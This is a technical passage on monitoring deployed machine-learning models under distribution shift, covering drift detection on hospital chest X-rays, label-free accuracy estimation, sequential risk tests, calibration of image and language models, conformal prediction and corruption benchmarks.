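Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, applied these methods to 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The X-rays were taken from January 2016 to December 2020. A classifier checked each image for 14 findings, and a language-processing program extracted the correct labels from radiologists' reports.

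Their main detector combined the 512 numbers an autoencoder produced for each image with the classifier's 14 outputs, then compared batches using MMD. For the pandemic, each batch contained 500 images from a 30-day window, with a 30-day gap between old and new. When too few patients came in to fill a batch, the researchers lengthened the window.

The classifier's average AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave of COVID-19. The detector flagged both the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that monitoring performance alone is a poor way to detect drift.

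That conclusion is correct, but performance monitoring may still have worked as intended. The classifier may have remained as good as before at detecting its 14 findings. COVID-19 was not one of them, so the AUROC could not measure how well the classifier handled it. Averaging also hid some changes. When the researchers simulated an influx of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more.

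Kore and colleagues see drift alarms mainly as a reason to check a model again. This is most useful when labels are late or expensive, but they argue that it can help even when a hospital checks performance regularly. In a simplified version of their example, 8% of a model's alerts are false for men and 20% for women. Each month the hospital reviews alerts for 90 men and 10 women, matching its patient mix, and finds that about 9% are false. If the mix changes so that nine in ten patients are women, the true figure rises to about 19%, but the hospital will keep finding 9% until it changes its sample. Automatic labels can also drift. Finlayson and colleagues mention that paying hospitals more for treating sepsis measurably increased recorded sepsis diagnoses.

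The detector's sensitivity varied across simulated changes in the patient population. With 4,000 images in each batch, it flagged a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it flagged an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference and warned that such a detector might protect some groups of patients better than others. With batches of 500, it never flagged an increase in male patients, even at 50%, but a small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. A drift alarm also doesn't show what changed. Feature attributions are a common way to explain an alarm, but statisticians dispute whether they are reliable.

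### Changes that never reach the output

Some changes in a classifier's features cancel out in the final layer and leave the logits unchanged. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, used this to create shifts that they knew were harmless. They took two public chest X-ray classifiers and moved the features of 2,000 images in directions that don't affect the logits. All 18 outputs stayed the same to more than 12 decimal places. A monitor that applied MMD to the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that applied MMD to the logits raised none.

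Badea and colleagues then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, darkening or rotating them. The feature monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the combinations of classifier and alteration, and the logit monitor for 52%. They measured harm mainly by the increase in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). The average change in the classifier's probabilities predicted this increase with less than half the error of a simple baseline. Despite the feature monitor's higher alarm rate, neither feature-based signal beat the baseline.

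However, when Badea and colleagues measured harm as a loss of AUROC, a feature-based signal gave the best predictions, and the average change in probabilities did worse than the baseline. Adding the same amount to every logit, for example, changes the probabilities but not the order of the patients, so it can worsen the Brier score without affecting AUROC. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a monitor.

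The alterations were artificial, and both classifiers, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, fell short of the 0.75 minimum that the researchers had set in advance. Two other networks, which reached 0.77, gave the same result for the harmless feature changes.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer can also estimate the model's accuracy on the new data instead of testing for any change. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. If the model gives its top answer a probability of 85% on average, the developer expects 85% of its answers to be right. This estimate is too high when the model is overconfident, which is common after a shift.

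*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence only to sort inputs into those above and below a threshold. The developer first measures the model's accuracy on labelled data from the old distribution. If the model is wrong on 10% of these inputs, the developer sets the threshold so that 10% of them fall below it, for example at a confidence of 0.7. If 25% of the new inputs fall below 0.7, ATC estimates an accuracy of 75%. A variant measures confidence by entropy instead of the top probability.

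Another method trains two models on the same data with different random seeds and estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs on which they disagree. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. Garg and colleagues adjusted the temperature on old data beforehand, and the ATC figures are for the entropy variant.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
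|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, noise, blur and similar damage | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but it was off by 11 points on new subtypes in Living-17, a dataset of broad ImageNet categories whose test images can show subtypes absent from training. This is probably because networks can be confident about things they have never learned, as the network that labelled dogs as trucks was. The Amazon result shows that the disagreement method, like an ensemble, can fail when its models agree on a wrong answer.

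### Why something has to be assumed about the shift

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data in every situation, because accuracy depends on the correct labels, which unlabelled data don't determine. For example, a hypothetical sepsis model flags every patient with a fever and nobody else. Out of 100 patients before the pandemic, 40 have a fever, and 20 of those have sepsis. Nobody without a fever has it. The model is wrong about the 20 patients who have a fever but not sepsis, so its accuracy is 80%.

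Now 70 out of 100 patients have a fever. At least three explanations fit this observation:

| What happened | Patients with sepsis | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More fevers, with the same risk of sepsis for each feverish patient (covariate shift) | 35 | 35 | 65% |
| More sepsis, with the same symptoms for patients with and without it (label shift) | 60 | 10 | 90% |
| A new virus causes 30 extra fevers, and sepsis is as common as before | 20 | 50 | 50% |

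The inputs and the model's outputs are the same in all three cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate each time. At least two of the three estimates will be wrong, and testing more patients for fever would not help.

Garg and colleagues prove that, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, a developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one relation between inputs and labels in that data.

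Such an assumption can make the calculation easy. If the developer knows that the change is a covariate shift, each old patient with a fever should count 70/40 = 1.75 times, so the 20 old errors become 35. This calculation also requires that the old data include every kind of input that now occurs. If the change is a label shift, the number of patients without sepsis has halved from 80 to 40, so the errors also halve, from 20 to 10. The third case follows neither rule and is closest to what Finlayson and colleagues describe at Michigan.

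ATC also assumes, though less visibly, that the share of new inputs above the confidence threshold chosen on the old data still matches the classifier's accuracy. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple model where the classifier relies partly on a misleading clue and that clue becomes less reliable. They also show that ATC overestimates accuracy if the range of the useful clue shrinks.

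### Models trained to disagree

Because ordinary models can make the same mistakes, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains extra classifiers to disagree with the deployed model on new inputs while agreeing with it on the training data. If they can disagree much more on the new inputs than on held-out familiar ones, the training data did not determine how to classify the new inputs, and the model's answers are less trustworthy. The method assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the correct labels does not, so it could not detect a change in what a fever indicates.

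*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) develops this idea into a monitor called D3M, which no longer needs the training data after deployment. This helps hospitals, which often can't get that data from vendors. D3M's guarantees for catching harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones hold only under certain assumptions, and the share of harmful shifts it caught varied noticeably from run to run.

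Ranking several models is easier than estimating the accuracy of one, because the ranking can be right even if every estimate is too high. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use at a new hospital by comparing classifiers trained on opposite guesses about the missing labels. Across three pairs of hospitals, the highest rank correlation with the models' true performance was 0.943, which for six models means that only two adjacent models were in the wrong order. Such a ranking can help a hospital choose a model but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough.

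### Monitoring without a fixed end

Running a monitor for months or years means testing repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Kore and colleagues repeated their test as the windows moved forward and did not correct for the repetition. With twelve independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Making each test stricter would reduce false alarms but also make real shifts harder to detect.

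Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a test that remains valid however often the developer looks at the results. It ignores changes in the inputs and tracks the model's errors. The alarm rule is

L(t) > U + ε

where U is an upper confidence bound on the error rate before deployment, ε is the increase that the developer is willing to tolerate, and L(t) is a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since deployment, after t labelled cases. If U is 9% and ε is 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once L(t) exceeds 14%.

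L(t) comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at the same time with a chosen probability. An ordinary confidence bound has that probability of being correct only at one sample size fixed in advance. If the developer sets the total false-alarm rate at 5%, a harmless shift has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, even if the monitor runs forever. The guarantee requires independent cases and a measure of error with a maximum value, but it holds for any type of shift, including one that changes what a fever indicates.

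L(t) is based on the average error rate since deployment, so a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 patients and then jumps to 30%. The average passes 15% only after another 333 patients, and the lower bound takes longer. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm if any test does. The guarantee is then on the average time until a false alarm.

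The greater difficulty is that the method needs correct labels for at least some cases, and in medicine these may arrive weeks later or never. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts how large the first model's error will be on each input. The developer uses old labelled data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that most inputs above it have large actual errors. The monitor then tracks the share of new inputs above the cut-off with the same kind of bounds.

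The second model can be quite inaccurate. In tests on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit records and health surveys, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. The inputs above the cut-off still included 40% to 90% of those with large errors, and the share of wrongly selected inputs was almost always below 25%.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of inputs that have small errors but fall above the cut-off does not increase after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds, but they found only small violations in realistic tests. Like other methods that work without labels, this one cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels, such as the new meaning of a fever.

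A hospital that can label a few cases can combine the two approaches. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this with a sequential test that controls false alarms. The test is based on prediction-powered inference, which uses a small labelled sample to correct estimates from a large unlabelled one.

### Oversight of medical AI since 2025

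*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that hospitals should check separately for changes in patient data and for loss of performance, and treat both checks as formal hypothesis tests. So far, regulators have mostly asked for advice on how to do this. On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requested comments on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect changes in their inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). In August 2026, it again asked for views on monitoring after approval, in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

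*Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026), written by a physician, describes a wider move in the same direction. During 2026, the UK, the EU and the US each shifted more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use. Harvey thinks this could benefit patients, but only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring, and warns that performance can decline unnoticed for months.

In November 2026, the nonprofit ECRI announced that it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating devices after deployment. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

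## Stated confidence when the data change

A hospital that has no labels for its new patients can estimate its model's accuracy from the model's average confidence, but only if the model is well calibrated. Calibration can get worse when the data change, even if the developer checked it carefully beforehand.

### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

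P(correct | confidence = p) = p

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. To check this, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. In this plot, called a reliability diagram, perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

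Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Here are 100 invented predictions in three bins:

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points |

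The ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 8 points. The average confidence is 81% and the accuracy is 75%, so the model is overconfident by 6 points on average. The ECE is larger because the underconfidence in the last bin adds to it instead of offsetting the overconfidence in the others.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome. It needs no bins, and lower scores are better. Here the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With several classes, researchers often add up the squared gaps for all of them. A right answer with 95% confidence contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one contributes 0.95² = 0.9025. The 100 predictions have a Brier score of 0.174.

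A model that gave every answer a confidence of 75% would have an ECE of 0 on the same data. Its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.188, because it would give the same confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time and answers that are right 60% of the time.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out in a wide bin, and chance alone can create a gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin with few predictions. For example, a model that is 75% confident and right 75% of the time will often get five or seven out of eight answers right instead of six, which is a gap of 12.5 percentage points. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared networks of one type using between 15 and 5,000 bins. The number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks had a higher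 or lower ECE.

### Temperature scaling

Older neural networks were often well calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that newer ones were more accurate but overconfident. A network with 110 layers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5 percentage points on the small images of CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident.

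Their remedy, temperature scaling, has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Compute the network's logits for each of them.
3. Find the temperature T that minimises −Σ log p(correct class) on these examples, where p is the softmax of the logits divided by T.
4. Divide the logits of every future input by this T.

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives the top class a logit of 3 and the other a logit of 1 for every picture. Its confidence is always 88%, but it is right on only 75% of the pictures. Temperature scaling divides both logits by the same number, the temperature. A confidence of 75% requires a difference of log 3, or 1.10, between the scaled logits, and the original difference is 2, so the best temperature is 2/1.10 = 1.82. Scaling doesn't change the network's weights or accuracy.

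This reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5 points to 1.3. A more flexible method, which multiplies the logits by a matrix of learned weights, overfitted the examples and raised the ECE to 25.5.

Guo and colleagues assume that the training data, the examples used to fit the temperature and the test data all come from the same distribution. If the cat-and-dog classifier receives blurry pictures, it might produce the same logits but be right only 60% of the time, while its scaled confidence would remain 75%. The right temperature for the blurry pictures would be 2/log 1.5 ≈ 4.9, but the developer would need labels for those pictures to find it.

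### Image classifiers from 2019 to 2021

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, each at five intensities. The methods included temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, several Bayesian methods and dropout, which repeatedly switches off random parts of one network and averages the predictions.

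Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on mildly distorted images, but its ECE rose sharply on heavily distorted ones. On a dataset of advertising clicks, where the researchers replaced some of the categories with random ones, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no calibration.

Ensembles were the most robust overall, and five networks provided most of the benefit. This is more likely because the members disagree more on distorted images, which makes their average less confident, than because of size alone. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help at medium and high levels of distortion. One Bayesian method beat ensembles on handwritten digits but was hard to get working on ImageNet, so results on digits were a poor guide to larger problems.

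Two years later, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families. The best calibrated included Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, two architectures that don't use convolutions (small filters that slide across an image). Their calibration worsened more slowly as images became more distorted. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones.

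The two studies seem to disagree about whether good calibration on familiar data predicts good calibration after a shift, but they compared different things. Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of calibrating the same network and found that it usually does not. Minderer and colleagues compared different networks and found that those best calibrated on ImageNet were also among the best calibrated on several shifted versions of it. A developer can therefore learn something about a network's calibration after a shift from its calibration on familiar data, but much less from how far temperature scaling improves calibration on that data.

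Minderer and colleagues also asked how much calibration matters compared with accuracy when a system can decline to answer. They compared two networks, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had the lower overall penalty when the system declined no more than 70% of inputs.

### Networks that are underconfident

By 2025, some image networks were underconfident, the opposite of the problem temperature scaling was meant to solve. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the newer networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4 points, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8. Temperature scaling reduced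 the ECEs to 1.6 and 2.1 points, respectively.

The newer networks became better calibrated after a shift. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of test images collected by the original procedure, their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older networks rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which partly corrects a network that starts out underconfident.

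Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence, which then no longer offsets the overconfidence caused by shift. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 80% on familiar pictures and is right on 88% of them. A temperature of about 0.7 corrects this. On shifted pictures, the unscaled confidence is 72% and the accuracy is 70%, a gap of 2 points. The same temperature raises the confidence to 79%, and the gap grows to 9 points.

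EVA behaved this way in the experiments. At the two highest levels of image distortion, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. For ConvNeXt, scaling improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. Hekler and colleagues still recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for practical use. Their results support this recommendation for mild shifts but not for severe ones.

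These patterns did not hold for medical images. On four medical datasets, the convolutional networks ConvNeXt and ResNet were better calibrated than the transformers. When the researchers distorted pictures of skin lesions, calibration and accuracy both got worse for every network, including the newer ones. They suspect that the robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures. Minderer and colleagues had pointed to architecture instead, because pretraining one family on 300 million images rather than 1.3 million had no consistent effect on its calibration, but neither study was designed to determine the cause.

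### Which remedies held under natural shifts

Artificial distortions may not represent the changes in data that occur in real use. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples from another hospital and wildlife photographs from new locations.

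Starting from a large pretrained model improved calibration under shift, whichever calibration method was applied afterward. A comparison of networks of the same size showed that the benefit came from pretraining, not size. This is consistent with the result on 300 million images, because that experiment varied the amount of pretraining, while this one compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch.

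Ensembles also performed well under shift, even with only three members. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked best under shift, while scaling the average often gave better calibration on familiar data.

For single models, the most effective remedy was to add unrelated pictures to the examples used to fit the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about one for every ten familiar examples, and labelled each with equal probability for every class. In the cat-and-dog example, adding ten texture pictures with the same logits as the pets to 100 familiar pictures would lower the target confidence from 75% to (75 + 5)/110, or 73%, and raise the temperature from 1.82 to 2.04.

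Textures help a model to judge mammograms because they make it less confident on every input, which is useful if its accuracy is about to fall. The lower confidence often worsens calibration on familiar data, much as with the underconfident networks that Hekler and colleagues tested. Adding textures to ensembles also often made calibration worse.

Other remedies helped less. Density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature according to how far an input lies from the training data, had mixed effects even though it was designed for shifted data. Label smoothing and entropy regularisation are changes to the training loss that discourage confident predictions. Used together without any later calibration, they gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. But once the researchers applied a calibration method after training, no training loss was consistently better than the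 ordinary one.

### Language models on harder questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 language models to answer six sets of questions and state their confidence as a number. Five were reasoning models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The others were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

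The average does not show how the results differed between easy and hard questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, where they were right 59% of the time. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, every model except the smallest Llama model was underconfident.

These tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test that let them vary only the difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the person's age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability.

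| Margin | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models' stated confidence moved in the right direction but not far enough. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

Harder questions are not necessarily a distribution shift, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these models trained on. But the result shows how a change in the questions can worsen calibration. If a developer checks a model on easy questions and users then ask hard ones, its accuracy will fall further than its confidence. Rewording a question can also change the stated confidence, which is hard to interpret when a question has several correct answers. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not hold for the stronger models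 of late 2026.

### New tasks and new languages

Some researchers train language models to state better-calibrated confidence and then test them on unfamiliar tasks. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each model states its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering.

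The two confidence numbers have different targets. Suppose the model attempts a problem four times and succeeds three times. The target for the first number is 0.75 in every attempt, because before reasoning the model can only estimate its chance of success. The target for the second is 1 if that attempt's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model receives a reward of 1 − (confidence − target)² for each number, and a separate reward for answering correctly.

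The table shows the second number for the larger model on the mathematics test and on three tests unlike those used in its calibration training: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Training rewarded the comparison model for correct answers but not for calibration. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE, no calibration reward | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
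|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82% | 16.2 | 2.2 | 79.7 |
| GPQA | 58% | 40.0 | 2.5 | 73.1 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 41.8 | 11.1 | 85.7 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 94.2 | 39.9 | 67.3 |

The accuracy figures are for CALIBER. The training carried over well to GPQA, partly to TriviaQA and poorly to SimpleQA. An ECE of 39.9 points on SimpleQA is a large improvement, but the model could still average about 45% confidence while being right only 5% of the time. The mathematics result may slightly overstate the improvement, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test to choose which version of the model to keep.

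They also swapped the two targets to see whether matching them to the right moment mattered. On mathematics, the smaller model was slightly better calibrated with the swapped targets, with an ECE of 2.4 points instead of 2.8. But on all three new tasks, both models were worse calibrated with the swap. A developer who tested only on familiar problems could easily have chosen the version that was worse calibrated on new ones.

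CALIBER needs correct answers for training. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) proposes BASC, a method that needs only questions. The model answers each question twice, and the developer records whether the answers agree. Each answer also has a score, which can be the average probability of the words in the response or the output of a small predictor trained on the model's internal features. The developer learns little from a single pair, but over many questions can learn how often answers with a given score agree with a second attempt. BASC uses this rate as the confidence. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

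Zollo and colleagues tested nine models: five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, two Nemotron models and two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They fitted the method on one group of languages or one dataset and tested it on another. The table gives ECE in points.

| Source of confidence | No shift | New languages | New mathematics dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
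| Word probabilities | 19.7 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
| Stated confidence | 26.8 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 39.8 |
| BASC on word probabilities | 6.9 | 8.1 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| BASC with a trained predictor | 8.3 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.7 |

The first column averages over all datasets, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Recalibrating the word probabilities gave the best result without a shift, but it made the probabilities worse on a new mathematics dataset because the relation between word probabilities and agreement had changed. The trained predictor did better under shift, though it barely improved on the raw probabilities on the mathematics dataset.

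Agreement is also an imperfect substitute for correctness. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, BASC will learn to assign that answer high confidence.

### Conformal prediction

Zollo and colleagues prove that BASC becomes calibrated to the rate of agreement as the number of questions grows, but a shift removes this guarantee. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, instead of one answer and a confidence. A shift can also remove this guarantee.

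The developer takes n labelled examples that the model did not train on and computes the score s = 1 − p(correct class) for each. The score is high when the model gave the correct class a low probability. For the prediction set to omit the correct class at most a fraction α of the time, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. The set for a new input x contains every class c for which 1 − p(c) is at most q.

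With 99 examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 15%. For a photograph that a classifier gives 60% for husky, 30% for malamute and 10% for wolf, the set is husky and malamute.

The coverage guarantee is

P(correct class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, although a poor one will produce large sets. The proof requires the old examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this requirement. The score of the new input's correct class is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among all the scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

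A shift breaks this assumption. If the new photographs are blurry, the model will tend to give the correct class a lower probability than before, so that class's score will exceed q more than 10% of the time. The sets may not grow enough to compensate, and nothing in the output will show that coverage has fallen.

Weighting can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. Each old example counts in proportion to

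w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the old data

Suppose 80 of 100 old photographs show daylight scenes and 20 show night scenes, while 60% of new photographs show night scenes. Each daylight example gets a weight of 40/80 = 0.5 and each night example a weight of 60/20 = 3. The developer then finds the threshold below which 90% of the total weight lies, including the new input's weight and treating its score as infinitely high. This is the same kind of correction as counting each old patient with a fever 1.75 times in the sepsis example.

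The correction leaves less information to work with, because a few examples now have much of the total weight. A common measure of what remains is (Σw)²/Σw², which is 100²/200 = 50 here, so the 100 examples provide about as much information as 50 equally weighted ones. If the new input's own weight exceeds 10% of the total, the prediction set has to include every class.

The exact guarantee also requires that the developer know the weights. The developer usually has to estimate them from unlabelled data, and errors in the estimate can reduce coverage. The old data must include every kind of input that now occurs, so weighting can't help with semantic shift. For example, if someone gives a pet classifier a picture of a teapot, no set of breeds contains the correct answer.

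Even without a shift, the 90% guarantee applies only to average coverage over all inputs. It would still hold if coverage were 94% on nine-tenths of inputs and 54% on the rest.

### Good calibration and missed inputs

Calibration has the same limitation, because it describes groups of predictions. In Finlay and colleagues' experiments, one of the rival methods had an ECE of only 2.3 points on mathematics with the larger model, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 50.8, about the same as guessing. It had apparently learned to state nearly the same confidence for every problem, close to its average accuracy of 83%.

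A model's confidence can be useful for comparing familiar inputs but still be misleading on unfamiliar ones. When Ovadia and colleagues gave images of letters from the Not-MNIST dataset to classifiers trained on handwritten digits, most methods still produced confident predictions.

A few inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes barely affect its expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a pet classifier receives 9,990 photographs of cats and dogs, labels each with 99% confidence and is right about 99% of them. It also receives ten photographs of teapots and labels each one "cat" with 99% confidence. Its accuracy over all 10,000 photographs is 98.9%, so its ECE is only 0.1 percentage points.

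## Corrupted images and reworded prompts: measuring sensitivity to noise

A developer can measure a model's sensitivity to noise by changing an input in a way that shouldn't matter, such as adding grain to a photograph or rewording a question, and checking how much the output changes. Unlike measuring calibration, this often doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the standard method for images. They made 75 altered versions of each ImageNet validation photograph, using 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. There are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather or lighting, and four digital effects such as JPEG compression. The benchmark, ImageNet-C, tests how a classifier copes with corruptions it hasn't met before, so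 its creators discourage training on them. (Ovadia and colleagues used similar distortions to test calibration.)

ImageNet-C measures average performance rather than the worst case. It applies the same corruptions to the test images for every network, whereas an adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to fool a particular network.

The corruption error for one kind of corruption, c, is

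CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ A(s, c)

where E(s, c) is the classifier's error rate at severity s, A(s, c) is the error rate of an early image network called AlexNet, and both sums run over the five severities. Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes easy and hard corruptions more comparable. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage, so AlexNet itself scores 100.

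A lower mCE doesn't necessarily mean lower sensitivity. Suppose a classifier's error rates in fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. But if the classifier gets 24% of clean pictures wrong and AlexNet 44%, fog raises both error rates by the same amounts. The classifier does better in fog only because it is more accurate on clean pictures. The relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's error rate on clean pictures first, is 100%.

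Real networks showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean pictures, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, and its mCE was 76.7. By the relative measure, however, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

They also proposed a more direct measure of sensitivity, the flip probability. A second benchmark, ImageNet-P, turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for example by sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps between frames at which the predicted class changes. If the prediction changes three times in 30 steps, the flip probability is 10%. Measuring it requires no labels, and a classifier that gives the same wrong answer for every frame has a flip probability of zero.

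Current networks do much better on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 for its network and 24.1 for the predecessor, DINOv2, where lower is better. DINOv3 also classifies 88.4% of clean pictures correctly, against 76.1% for ResNet-50, so part of the improvement again comes from higher general accuracy.

### The choice of corruption

Average accuracy across many kinds of image corruption can hide large losses on a few of them. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models on pictures altered in 49 ways, most of them at three severities, for 133 settings in total. On MMBench, a set of questions about pictures, most mild corruptions lowered a typical model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point, but each of the nine main models lost between 26 and 34 points in its worst setting. The largest losses came from resampling (changing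 a picture's resolution) and geometric distortion. Testing only noise, compression and lighting would have made the models look much more robust.

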